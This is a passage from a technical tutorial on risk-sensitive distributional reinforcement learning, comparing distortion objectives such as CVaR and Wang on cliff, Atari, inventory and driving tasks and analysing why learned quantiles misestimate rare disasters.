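| CPW(0.71), as IQN uses it | 9.2% | 0.96% | 2.0% |
| Neutral | 4.0% | 0.41% | 0.41% |
| Wang(−0.75), averse | 0.62% | 0.062% | 0.034% |
| CVaR(0.1), averse | 0.40% | 0.040% | 0.041% |

The averse agents behave differently from the neutral one only in a narrow range of slip probabilities. At 1 per cent, all the agents take the long route, and at 0.01 per cent, they all take the edge. At 0.1 per cent, the robot falls on 1 per cent of its trips along the edge. The neutral agent still takes the edge and averages −13, while the averse agents take the long route and always get −16. Their average is 3 points lower, but their worst tenth of trips averages −16, compared with −22 for the neutral agent. A designer needs a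 test task in this range to check that a distortion works.

The risk-seeking agent gives up far more average return than the risk-averse one. At a slip probability of 2 per cent, it still takes the route along the edge, which saves 4 points when it doesn't fall. It falls on 18 per cent of its trips, and its return averages about −30.

Distorting at every move hardly changes the CVaR agent, because CVaR's weighting function is a straight line up to α. Wang(−0.75) multiplies smaller probabilities by larger factors, so it gives ten small risks more weight than one risk of the same total size. It therefore becomes the most cautious agent in the table. Wang(1.5) becomes reckless, and at its switching point of 12.6 per cent the robot falls on 74 per cent of its trips.

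Pachal and colleagues trained agents on a similar cliff task, adjusting the policy directly instead of learning quantiles. The risk-neutral agent stayed far from the edge, and its returns averaged −16.0 and ranged from −24 to −16. The risk-seeking agent took the short route, and its returns averaged −13.6 and ranged from −123 to −12.

The ranges fit the theory, but the averages don't, because no agent can have a higher mean than one that really maximizes the mean. The seeking agent's standard deviation of 4.9 implies that it fell in at most about one episode in 400, and a neutral agent should accept that risk to save 4 points. So the neutral agent had probably settled on a route that was too cautious for its own objective. (The comparison isn't exact, because training included an extra penalty for distance from the goal, which the reported returns leave out.)

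The risk-seeking agent also had an unusual objective, the Gini deviation. This measure has h(t) = t − t² and equals half the average gap between two independent returns. It rewards only spread, so an agent that maximized it would fall often. The risk-seeking agent's better average must therefore come from how the objective affected training.

### IQN on six Atari games

Dabney and colleagues tested distorted objectives on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Qbert and Space Invaders. They compared risk-neutral IQN with versions using CPW(0.71), CVaR(0.1) and two Wang distortions, one risk-averse and the other, Wang(1.5), risk-seeking. Each agent used its distortion to choose both its moves and the action a* in the training target. The reported scores are ordinary averages for all agents, regardless of their objective.

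Both averse agents did much better than the neutral one on Asterix and Assault. CVaR(0.1), the more averse of the two, lost some performance on Qbert and Space Invaders. Wang(1.5) did no better than neutral on any game and significantly worse on three. CPW(0.71) performed almost exactly like the neutral agent. This is unsurprising because IQN's version of CPW trims both tails, which changes the average little unless one tail is much longer than the other.

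Dabney and colleagues had expected other effects, such as stronger exploration from a risk-seeking agent. They do not settle why the risk-averse agents gained, but suggest that caution may serve as a rule of thumb for surviving longer, which in many games goes with a higher score.

This guess is plausible because agents are trained on discounted rewards but scored on the undiscounted total. DQN-style agents usually play Atari with γ = 0.99, so rewards several hundred steps away hardly count in training. Suppose safe play earns 1 point per step and never loses, while bold play earns 1.2 points per step but ends the game with probability 0.001 at each step. The discounted mean return is 100 for safe play and 109 for bold play, so a risk-neutral agent plays boldly and scores about 1,200 points per game. A CVaR(0.1) agent plays safely, because the discounted CVaR is 100 for safe play and only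 about 46 for bold play, and it scores 10,000 in a game limited to 10,000 steps.

In this example, caution compensates for a short horizon, and a neutral agent with γ above about 0.995 would also play safely. Dabney and colleagues don't report how long the games lasted, so it is unknown whether this happened in Asterix and Assault. Survival also can't explain all the results, because Qbert and Space Invaders end when the player runs out of lives too, and CVaR(0.1) did worse there.

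Other explanations are possible because the distortion picked a* in the training target and so changed what the network learned. An agent that takes the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overestimate, and a rule based on the low quantiles is less likely to choose an action just because a few of its high quantiles are inflated.

The distortion also changed which situations the agent encountered. Markowitz and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, found that moderately pessimistic weights reduced costs and raised total reward in simulated control tasks. They attribute this to better exploration and a continual focus on the situations where the agent does badly. Their agents learned by policy gradient, so this explanation may not apply to IQN, but it doesn't depend on survival. Training agents with the distortion only in the target, only in action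 selection, in both and in neither would help separate these effects.

Some of the differences may be noise. IQN is the better agent overall, but in the IQN paper's table of single training runs, neutral IQN scores 25,750 on Qbert and QR-DQN scores 572,510, so results on that game evidently vary a lot. The gain on Asterix is also uncertain, since Lim and Malik later found that Markov selection for CVaR(0.25) did worse there than a neutral agent.

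Most importantly, the experiment doesn't test whether the risk-averse objectives work. CVaR(0.1) is meant to improve the worst tenth of games, and an average score can't show whether it did. The agent may have improved its worst games on Qbert, where its average score fell, and failed to improve them on Asterix, where its average rose.

### Caution in a warehouse and in traffic

Rawat does report the tail, for a simulated warehouse that orders stock over ten periods. Demand averages 3 units in most periods but 10 in one period out of five. Each missing unit costs 8 and each unsold unit costs 1. Rawat trained IQN neutrally and then let the same network act either on the mean or on CVaR(0.05). These are the averages over ten training runs, next to the exact solution:

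| Policy | Mean return | CVaR(0.05) | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 40.4 | −51.5 | 2.56 |
| IQN, acting on the mean | 34.9 | −57.5 | 3.21 |
| IQN, acting on CVaR(0.05) | 36.4 | −55.3 | 2.99 |

The CVaR agent did better than the risk-neutral agent both in the tail and on average, though the gain in the mean is less than two standard errors. The exact solution beats both learned policies even in the tail, so the CVaR agent hadn't traded average return for safety. It also ordered less than the neutral agent, although running out of stock is the expensive event. Caution seems to have partly cancelled an error in the learned values that made the neutral agent order too much. A designer can't count on caution to offset such errors in general.

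Driving gives a different picture. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, trained a version of QR-DQN in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator, with a penalty of 1 for every infraction. They then let the network drive 1,000 episodes on the mean and 1,000 on the quantile at level 0.1. They report the average distance between infractions, and dividing the total distance by it gives approximate counts:

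| Infraction | Acting on the 0.1 quantile | Acting on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in the opposite lane | 23 | 73 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0 | 28 |
| Hitting a car | 150 | 64 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 175 | 171 |
| Distance driven | 104.7 km | 98.7 km |

Mavrin and colleagues conclude that the low quantile improves safety on almost every measure except collisions with cars. That is correct for each measure taken separately, but the increase in collisions with cars cancels the other gains, so the total number of infractions, which the training reward penalised, hardly changed. The average impact of a collision with a car fell by about half. This would fit a car that brakes more often and gets hit from behind, but the results don't show which car hit the other. A cautious agent can only learn to avoid what the reward penalises, and this reward penalised a collision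 at speed no more than a wheel in the wrong lane.

### Risk-seeking as a way to explore

An agent that always takes the action with the best current estimate may never discover a better one. A standard remedy is optimism, in which the agent favours actions that might turn out to be good and finds out by trying them. High quantiles seem to offer a source of optimism that needs little extra computation, since a distributional agent learns them anyway.

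During training, the spread of the learned quantiles reflects both randomness in the returns and errors in estimates that have not yet converged. Exploration should respond only to the estimation errors, which more data can remove.

Mavrin and colleagues show the problem in a task with ten slot machines. The best machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 1, and the others' have a standard deviation of 5. If the agent adds one standard deviation to each estimated mean, a machine with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 2.5. One with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 5, so the agent prefers the worse machine however often it has tried both.

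They solve this by multiplying the spread by c√(log t / t), where t is the number of steps so far. With c = 50, their setting for Atari, the multiplier is 4.2 after 1,000 steps, 0.19 after a million and 0.06 after ten million, when their training runs end. The agent therefore starts strongly risk-seeking and becomes nearly risk-neutral.

The bonus also measures spread only above the median, so a long lower tail does not increase an action's bonus. The evidence for this restriction is weaker. Mavrin and colleagues report that it helped in a second slot-machine task, but as they describe the task, the best machine has a long lower tail and the others have long upper tails, so the bonus should favour the wrong machines. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the truncation for lacking a theoretical guarantee, and reports more efficient exploration with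 a more accurate estimate of the variance.

On 49 Atari games, the agent with the decaying bonus collected on average 483 per cent more reward than QR-DQN over the course of training. A few huge gains, such as the one on Venture, can dominate that average. The agent's results on games that are hard to explore are more informative: it beat QR-DQN on 12 of 14. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the new agent also dropped the occasional random actions that QR-DQN used to explore. But Mavrin and colleagues also tried a constant multiplier on Venture, and performance dropped sharply.

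This helps to explain why Wang(1.5) did badly in IQN's experiment. It acts like a bonus for spread in returns that never fades, so the agent keeps favoring actions with random returns throughout training and during evaluation. A bonus that fades over training avoids both problems.

Some exploration methods resemble risk-seeking but are not meant to reward risk. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) introduces ReMax, which evaluates a policy by the expected maximum over several sampled actions, as if the agent could try again and keep the best result. Pow(2) also uses an expected maximum, but over three returns of the same action. Its bonus therefore depends on how much that action's returns vary, whereas the stated purpose of ReMax is to deal with limited knowledge of the actions' values.

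### Changing the risk level during training

Optimism can also help agents learn to cooperate. Suppose two robots each choose whether to lift a box or wait. If both lift, each gets 10. A robot that lifts alone gets −10, and a robot that waits gets 2. While its partner is still experimenting and lifts half the time, a robot gets 0 on average for lifting and 2 for waiting. A risk-neutral robot therefore learns to wait, its partner does the same, and neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. A robot that averages only the upper half of its returns values lifting at 10 and keeps trying. Once both robots lift reliably, a risk-neutral robot would also lift, so the optimism is no longer necessary.

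An optimistic agent can mistake luck for cooperation. If lifting gives a reward of 10 or −10 on a coin flip, whatever the partner does, the optimistic robot keeps lifting for an average reward of 0. To address this, Lyu and Amato (2020), in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of IQN that starts with optimistic quantile levels and approaches neutral as the agents stop exploring. The distortion affects how the agent chooses actions and, unlike some earlier methods for teams, doesn't inflate the value estimates. They report more stable learning and more frequent convergence to the best joint policy, but these results are for the schedule combined with a second technique, which adjusts the learning rate when a partner seems to be exploring.

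*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) uses the same idea for teams whose members each see only part of the situation. It begins with a risk-seeking objective and gradually lowers the risk parameter, so that the final policy is a solution to the risk-neutral problem. The risk-seeking phase is only meant to lead training towards a better local optimum.

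According to the overview in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), Oh and colleagues (2022) used a schedule that moved from risk-seeking to risk-averse levels, and Cho and colleagues (2023) randomised the risk criterion to avoid biased optimism. Zhang, Chang and colleagues vary the quantile weights within each training episode because, they argue, an agent with one risk level per episode gets little practice in changing that level partway through.

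*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that chooses its risk level at each step based on how unfamiliar the state is. To measure unfamiliarity, the agent has a second network that learns to imitate a fixed random network, and the imitation error is larger in unfamiliar states. A distortion alone does not provide this measure of the agent's ignorance. In simulated locomotion tasks, the best reported result was seven times fewer failures than with fixed risk levels or none.

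Changing the risk level during training makes results harder to interpret. If the level returns to neutral, the mean return is a fair test of the finished agent. If it ends at an averse level, the designer has to test the tail of the return distribution at that level, and a gain in the mean only shows that the schedule helped the agent learn.

### Over-caution, inaction and gambling

A histogram of returns from test episodes shows more than their average does, especially next to the histogram of a neutral agent on the same task. In the cliff example with a slip probability of 0.1 per cent, 99 per cent of the neutral agent's returns are −12 and 1 per cent are −112, while a cautious agent's returns are all −16. The cautious agent gives up the best returns to avoid the worst, as a cautious agent should.

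An over-cautious agent loses the best returns without improving the worst. If the edge were perfectly safe, a robot that still took the long route would get −16 on every trip instead of −12. A CVaR(α) agent comes close to this when α is very low, because it leaves the edge once the chance of a fall exceeds 0.04α, which is one fall in 2,500 trips at α = 0.01. Over-caution can also come from training, as it probably did for the neutral agent of Pachal and colleagues.

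In the extreme case, a risk-averse agent does nothing, which produces a tall bar at the return for inaction in a histogram of returns. Suppose a delivery earns 10, but 1 per cent of trips end in a crash with a return of −100. The average return of setting out is 8.9, but its CVaR(0.1) is (0.01 × −100 + 0.09 × 10)/0.1 = −1, so a CVaR(0.1) agent stays in the depot and gets 0.

Staying put is optimal here for any α below 0.11, so more training won't help, and the designer has to change the objective. Under an equal mix of the mean and CVaR(0.1), setting out scores 3.95, which is enough to get the robot moving. To tell whether an idle agent is following its objective or has learned wrong values, the designer can run a simple active policy and compute the same risk measure from its returns. If the active policy scores higher than staying put, the agent has learned wrong values. It is unlikely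 to correct them itself, because it collects no data on the trips it doesn't take.

Gambling splits the returns into two groups, with the mean between them. At a slip probability of 2 per cent, the Wang(1.5) robot has 82 per cent of its returns at −12 and 18 per cent at −112, for a mean of −30. The neutral robot's returns are all at −16, so the Wang(1.5) robot has both better and worse returns than the neutral robot, and a lower mean.

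If an agent meant to be cautious gambles instead, the first thing to check is whether a mix-up of conventions has reversed the distortion, since this produces no error message. A correctly implemented static CVaR agent can also gamble once its threshold is out of reach. A separate histogram of episodes that began badly helps distinguish the two cases, because a static CVaR agent gambles mostly after a bad start, while an agent with a reversed distortion gambles from the first move.

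## Why learned quantiles go wrong in the tails

A cautious agent chooses actions by their lowest learned quantiles, which are usually the least accurate. Some of the error comes from outcomes that are rare even when the agent has taken the action many times, and some comes from actions the agent has hardly tried. Longer training reduces the error from rare outcomes, but the agent may never try the neglected actions enough to correct their estimates.

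### Rare outcomes and rarely tried actions

Suppose a warehouse robot has crossed a wet patch of floor 50,000 times and slipped 50 times. Its estimated chance of slipping is 0.1 per cent, with a standard error of only 0.014 percentage points. The robot has also used a loading ramp four times without an accident. It can learn almost nothing about the ramp's lower tail from those four trips, because even if accidents happened on one trip in ten, it would have a 66 per cent chance of completing four trips without one.

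The learned quantiles don't show this difference. The network outputs a full set of quantiles for both actions, and those for the ramp mostly reflect what it has learned about places that look similar.

The two problems can combine. After a slip, the robot is in a state it has visited only 50 times, and it may have tried braking half the time and steering the other half. By the distributional Bellman equation, the lower tail for crossing the wet floor consists largely of the returns that follow a slip. The tail of an action tried 50,000 times therefore depends on estimates based on about 25 trials each.

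Caution makes some of these errors last, because a robot that overestimates the danger of the ramp stays away and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. If it underestimates the danger, it eventually has an accident to learn from.

### Too few samples in the tail

Now take an action that the agent has tried n times, and suppose that it estimates the quantile at level τ from those n returns. For large n, the variance of the estimate is about

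τ(1 − τ) / (n f(q)²)

where q is the true quantile and f(q) is the density there, meaning the probability per unit of return. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, use this formula to explain why quantile regression struggles with rare failures. The numerator shrinks towards the ends of the distribution, which helps. But the density usually shrinks too, and the formula divides by its square.

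The table gives n times the variance for three return distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Student's t with three degrees of freedom is a standard heavy-tailed example.

| Return distribution | Level 0.5 | Level 0.01 | Level 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Normal | 1.57 | 13.9 | 88 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.62 | 94 | 4,000 |

For a normal return, estimating the 0.01 quantile as precisely as the median takes about nine times as many samples, and the 0.001 quantile takes 56 times as many. For the heavy-tailed return, the 0.001 quantile takes more than 6,000 times as many. A low level doesn't by itself make a quantile hard to estimate. The uniform return's density is as high at the lower end as anywhere else, so its extreme quantiles are the easiest to estimate.

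The formula also assumes that the agent has seen many returns beyond the quantile. With only 100 returns drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sample quantile at level 0.001 is the lowest return. This averages about −2.5, while the true quantile is −3.1, so the estimate is too high on average as well as noisy.

Where the return jumps from ordinary values to a disaster, the density is zero and the formula fails. Suppose an action loses 100 with probability 0.012 and otherwise returns 0. Its true quantile at level 0.01 is −100, but 1,000 samples contain fewer than ten losses about a quarter of the time, and the sample quantile is then 0. An average over the tail is less fragile than a single quantile. With nine losses in the sample, the estimate of CVaR(0.01) is −90.

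Somavaji NS and his co-authors illustrate this scarcity with a simulation. They add up 50 steps, each with a small chance of a failure that incurs a penalty of 100, and repeat this 10,000 times for each of three failure rates. By the binomial formula, a total of −300 or worse should occur about 4,600 times at a failure rate of 5 per cent per step, 140 times at 1 per cent and 20 times at 0.5 per cent. An agent rarely gets 10,000 complete returns from one state, so it has to learn the tail from far fewer examples. The paper also cites a finding that quantile regression tends to under-cover at extreme levels. For the lower tail of returns, this would mean that more than 1 per cent of returns fall below the estimated 0.01 quantile.

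Picking the action with the highest estimated quantile turns estimation noise into upward bias. Suppose four actions have identical normal returns, and the agent estimates the quantile at level 0.01 from 1,000 samples of each. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.12. The highest of the four estimates is too high by about 0.1 on average, and at level 0.001 by about 0.2. The agent then uses this inflated value in its training targets, which carries the error back to earlier states.

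### Slow updates at extreme levels

QR-DQN and IQN adjust each quantile estimate θ a little after every sample, rather than collecting n returns and then reading off a quantile. The step is λ(τ − F(θ)) on average, where λ is the learning rate, τ is the quantile level, and F(θ) is the share of returns below θ. Close to the true quantile q, this average step is about λf(q) times the remaining error, where f is the density of returns. A low density therefore makes the average correction small for a given error.

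For a normal return with a standard deviation of 1 and λ = 0.01, the pull and the sampling noise work out as follows:

| Level | Updates to remove 63% of a small error | Standard deviation of the lasting noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 3,800 | 0.043 |
| 0.001 | 30,000 | 0.039 |

The tail estimates move slowly but are no noisier than the median estimate. At level 0.001, almost every sample gives the same tiny push upwards, so the updates vary little. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that, more generally, the pull on an estimate and the noise in its updates weaken together. They study quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD), which is QR-DQN's update with a fixed policy, the plain quantile loss and a table of estimates in place of the network.

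With a constant learning rate, early errors provably fade geometrically until only a noise floor remains, proportional to the square root of the learning rate. The guaranteed rate of fading is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of quantiles, so an agent with 200 quantiles may need 40 times as many updates as one with five to erase the effect of a bad starting point.

In a full agent the policy keeps changing, and the tail estimates lag furthest behind it. Suppose the policy in the table's setting changed slightly 5,000 updates ago. The median estimate has long since reached its new value, but the estimate at level 0.001 has moved only about 15 per cent of the way to its own, so it still mostly reflects the old policy.

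A distant loss takes longer still, because the update depends on the sign of the error and not on its size. Suppose an action loses 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns 0, and the estimate for level 0.0025 starts at 0. With λ = 0.1, each loss lowers the estimate by about 0.1, and the ordinary returns between two losses undo a quarter of that. The estimate needs about 1,300 losses, or 133,000 updates, to get from 0 to −100. (In a deep network the numbers would differ, because most optimizers rescale the steps and one step changes the estimates for many states at once.)

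### How a quantile grid can erase a disaster

More data eventually overcomes scarce tail samples and slow learning, but it doesn't remove the error from quantile projection, the step that replaces a distribution with m equally weighted quantiles after every Bellman update.

In an invented example, an episode lasts up to 100 steps. Each step has a 0.001 probability of a disaster, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, there is no discounting, and the agent knows which step it is on. The chance of a disaster during the episode is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

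A QR-DQN agent with 200 quantiles stores estimates of the return's quantiles at levels 0.0025, 0.0075 and so on. If the return at the last step is −100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, the quantile at level 0.0025 is already 0, so all 200 stored values are 0. One step earlier, the target is again −100 with probability 0.001, and otherwise one of these zeros. Projecting this target onto the 200 quantiles gives 200 zeros again. The same happens at every earlier step, so the learned return distribution at the start gives the loss zero probability.

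A single projection of the true distribution at the start would have put 19 of the 200 values at −100, which is a good approximation. The error comes from projecting at every step, because each projection discards that step's probability of disaster before the probabilities can add up.

No distortion can fix this, because all 200 quantile estimates are 0 and so is any weighted sum of them. Even a risk-neutral agent does worse here with QR-DQN than with ordinary DQN. DQN would learn the true mean return of −9.5, because it adds each step's small expected loss to the total. It would therefore accept a guaranteed loss of 5 to avoid the danger, while QR-DQN would not.

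With 200 quantiles, any disaster with a probability below 0.0025 per step disappears. Over 100 steps, this can hide a total risk of up to 22 per cent. More quantiles eventually solve the problem, but the error doesn't shrink steadily:

| Number of quantiles | Lowest level | Learned chance of a disaster (true value 9.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0% |
| 600 | 0.00083 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 10.0% |
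| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 9.5% |

With 600 quantiles, each quantile has a probability of 0.00167, so the disaster's probability of 0.001 rounds up to one whole quantile. The agent repeats that rounding error at every step, which makes the result too pessimistic, whereas with 200 quantiles it was too optimistic.

These figures come from exact projections, but learning from samples gives the same result. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) prove in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that, for a fixed policy and a finite number of states, QTD converges with probability 1 to the fixed points of the Bellman update followed by a quantile projection. For the example with 200 quantiles, the fixed point is all zeros. Their theorem requires a discount factor below 1, but discounting only changes the size of the loss, and the loss still disappears from the learned quantiles.

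The proof allows any rewards with a finite mean, whereas the usual results for learning the mean also require a finite variance. A single QTD update never moves an estimate by more than the learning rate, so one extreme reward can't move it far. The learning rates must add up to infinity and shrink faster than 1/log k, where k counts the updates. Rates of 1/√k qualify, although they shrink too slowly for the classical conditions. When Dabney and colleagues introduced IQN, they left open whether sample-based convergence results would extend to quantile methods. The theorem shows that they do when the estimates are stored in a table and the policy is fixed.

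Quantile estimates can converge to a region of values and keep moving within it. This happens when a range of values satisfies the definition of the quantile. Rowland and his co-authors give an example with two states and fixed rewards of 2 and −1, in which the estimated medians behave this way. The disaster example has the same problem with 500 quantiles. The lowest level is then exactly 0.001, so at the last step every value between −100 and 0 is a correct quantile, and two training runs can end with very different estimates of the worst case.

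### Why IQN can miss the same disaster

IQN has no fixed grid of quantile levels. At the last step, a perfect IQN would return −100 for every level below 0.001 and 0 for every level above it. One step earlier, the targets would combine this probability with that step's own, and repeating this back to the first step would give the correct total of 9.5 per cent. Dabney et al. write that the approximation error depends on the size of the network and the amount of training, and no longer on the number of quantiles.

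That condition is hard to meet for rare disasters, because the network's output has to drop by 100 within the lowest thousandth of its input range. The network receives the quantile level as 64 cosine waves, and even the fastest takes about 0.016 to go from peak to trough, 16 times the width of the interval where the drop must occur. Later layers can combine these waves into a sharper step, but only if training leads them to.

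The training loss penalizes learned quantiles only slightly for leaving out a rare disaster. Suppose ordinary returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Under the plain quantile loss, leaving out the disaster at the last step raises the average loss by about 0.00005, roughly as much as shifting every quantile by 0.02. A network of limited size can therefore reduce its loss more by making small improvements in the middle of the distribution than by representing the disaster. If it omits the disaster at the last step, the targets for earlier steps will also omit it.

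IQN's random choice of levels adds to the difficulty. Eight uniform draws, which Dabney and colleagues found sufficient for most of the gain in average score, include a level below 0.01 only about 8 per cent of the time, and one below 0.001 only 0.8 per cent of the time. The network learns about the disaster at the last step only when a level below 0.001 is drawn for a transition in which the disaster happens. With 32 transitions from that step per update and eight levels for each, this happens about once in 3,900 updates. QR-DQN, by contrast, trains its lowest quantile on every transition. Averaged over many updates, both agents give the bottom half per cent of levels the same weight, but in IQN that weight comes from infrequent draws.

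Huber smoothing of the loss, which both agents use, also pulls the lowest estimates inward. But in the disaster example, smoothing with the usual threshold of 1 lowers QR-DQN's lowest estimate at the last step from 0 to −0.4, because it weakens the push from nearby returns but not the push from the distant disaster. This difference is far too small to change what a cautious agent does.

### How many samples a given accuracy takes

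Convergence theorems describe what happens after unlimited data. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, instead bound the error after a given number of samples. Their method draws n samples of the reward and next state for every state and action, builds a model of the environment from them, and computes the quantile fixed point of that model for a given policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, no quantile in any state differs from the fixed point of the true environment by more than

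C √(m log(6Sm/δ) / n)

where S is the number of states and C depends on the environment. Leaving aside the logarithm, which grows slowly, the worst error is of order √(m/n). Going from 50 quantiles to 200 doubles the bound, and it takes four times as many samples to bring it back down. This is plausible because a finer grid has a lower lowest level, with fewer samples beyond it.

The bound covers only sampling error. A separate theorem in the same paper bounds the projection error by 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the true quantile function between two levels 1/(2m) apart. This bound goes to zero as m grows if the quantile function is continuous, but if the function jumps by 100 at some level, the bound stays at 100/(1 − γ) or more for any number of quantiles.

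Cheng, Peng and Zhang also prove that the errors are approximately normal for large n, and that no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in the limit. But for averages of a smooth function of the return, their bound on the error of the normal approximation is of order m^(13/4)/n^(1/4), up to logarithms. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative only when n exceeds m¹³, which is about a billion for five quantiles and 8 × 10²⁹ for 200. The approximation may well be accurate at much smaller n, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so confidence intervals based on the approximation need checking by simulation.

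QTD, which learns without building a model, can match the √(m/n) rate. Cheng, Li and their co-authors prove that its error after T updates of every state is of order √(m/T), again up to logarithms, if the learning rate after t updates is c/(t + t₀). The constant c has to exceed a minimum that depends on m and on properties of the environment that a designer wouldn't normally know, and t₀ has to be large enough to keep the first steps small. Their simulation, with one state, one action and seven quantiles, supports the predicted rates. Its lowest quantile level is 0.07, so it has little bearing on rare disasters.

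### When extra quantiles cost nothing

The factor √m suggests that a finer grid could make the tail estimates worse. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show that whether it does depends on the reward distribution and on how the error is measured. If the density of the rewards stays above some positive constant over their whole range, the factor disappears, and the largest error of any quantile is of order 1/√n for every m at once.

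If the density falls to zero at the ends of the range, the error bound depends on how the error is measured. The p-Wasserstein error is the p-th root of the average of the quantiles' errors, each raised to the power p. With p = 1, it is the average error. Larger p gives more weight to the largest errors, and at p = ∞ the p-Wasserstein error is the largest single error. Cheng and Zhang prove that for every p up to 2, the error is still of order 1/√n, regardless of the number of quantiles m. For larger p, the bound is m^(1/2 − 1/p)/√n. With 200 quantiles, the factor m^(1/2 − 1/p) is 3.8 at p = 4 and 14 at p = ∞.

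A large error in a single quantile would explain the exponent. Suppose the lowest of m quantiles has an error of √(m/n) and the others have errors of about 1/√n. The average gives the lowest quantile a weight of 1/m, so it contributes m^(1/2 − 1/p)/√n to the total. At p = 2 the powers of m cancel, leaving 1/√n.

A better method can't avoid this growth in general. Cheng and Zhang construct a two-state environment whose reward density has infinitely many thin regions near its lower end. For certain values of m, the lowest quantile falls in one of these regions, and the variance of its estimate grows almost in proportion to m. They prove that for p above 2, every estimator faces this growth in that environment, up to logarithmic factors. The environment is artificial, but it rules out a general guarantee without this growth.

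For a risk-sensitive agent, the result for p = 2 is the most useful one. An agent that maximizes a distorted expectation needs an accurate weighted average, and it can tolerate one bad quantile if the weight on it is small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error of a distorted expectation is at most the 2-Wasserstein error times √(∫ h′(v)² dv), where h′ is the slope of the weighting function. This factor depends only on the distortion:

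| Objective | Largest possible error, as a multiple of the 2-Wasserstein error |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1 |
| Wang(−0.75) | 1.32 |
| Pow(−2) | 1.34 |
| CVaR(0.1) | 3.2 |
| CVaR(0.01) | 10 |

So where the theorem applies, the sampling error of a CVaR(0.1) score shrinks like 1/√n regardless of the number of quantiles. A designer therefore has no statistical reason to use few quantiles, and can reduce the projection error by using many. More extreme objectives need more samples. In the table, the factor for CVaR(0.01) is √10 times as large as the factor for CVaR(0.1), so the same guarantee takes ten times as many samples.

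### What the sample bounds assume

All three analyses with sample bounds assume a finite table of states, a fixed policy and a generative model, which is a simulator that produces a fresh sample from any state on request. They also assume that the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have a continuous density that is positive everywhere between those limits. (They add a technical condition that keeps the quantiles away from the points where the density may change abruptly.)

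These assumptions exclude several of the problems described above. With a generative model, every state gets the same number of samples, so the robot would have tried the ramp as often as the wet floor. Overestimates don't affect which actions a fixed policy picks, and the tail estimates don't have to catch up with a changing policy. Using a table also avoids the errors that can arise when a network fits the middle of the distribution at the expense of the tail. The bounds therefore describe the most favourable case, and errors should be larger for a deep agent that learns from its own experience.

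The disaster example falls outside the theory for a different reason. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, its reward is 0 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 1, so it has no density. Spreading a little probability over the gap would satisfy the assumptions, but the constant C in the √(m/n) bound can grow with the inverse of the return's density, so having so little probability in the gap can make the guarantee too weak to use. The projection bound also remains large until the grid is fine enough to resolve the disaster.

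The convergence theorem of Rowland and colleagues covers a reward that takes only two values. It guarantees that QTD converges to the projected fixed point, but in this example, with 200 quantiles, that fixed point assigns the disaster zero probability.

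## Getting better estimates of rare bad outcomes

An agent that has seen only five accidents can improve its estimate of the tail by collecting more examples or by assuming something about the tail's shape. Extreme value theory provides such an assumption, while oversampling and better exploration change the data. Another approach adds penalties to the training loss, but it is less clear that this improves the estimate at all.

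### Fitting a curve to the tail

Engineers who design a dam to withstand a thousand-year flood may have only a century of records. They fit a curve to the large floods in those records and use it to estimate how high a thousand-year flood would be. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small values, explains which curves to use.

For returns, the method starts with a threshold u in the lower tail, such as the quantile at level 0.05. Every return Z below the threshold has an excess x = u − Z. A theorem named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan states that, for most common distributions, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) as the threshold moves further into the tail. Under the GPD, the probability of an excess of x or less is

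H(x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the probability of larger excesses declines. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential distribution, 1 − e^(−x/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and a negative ξ means no return can fall more than σ/|ξ| below the threshold.

If a fraction p of returns lies below u, the quantile at any lower level τ is

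F⁻¹(τ) = u − (σ/ξ)[(p/τ)^ξ − 1]

These are the results for an invented action with u = −10, p = 0.05 and σ = 4:

| Shape ξ | Quantile at 0.01 | CVaR(0.01) | Quantile at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16.4 | −20.4 | −25.6 |
| 0.25 | −17.9 | −25.9 | −36.5 |
| 0.5 | −19.9 | −37.8 | −58.6 |

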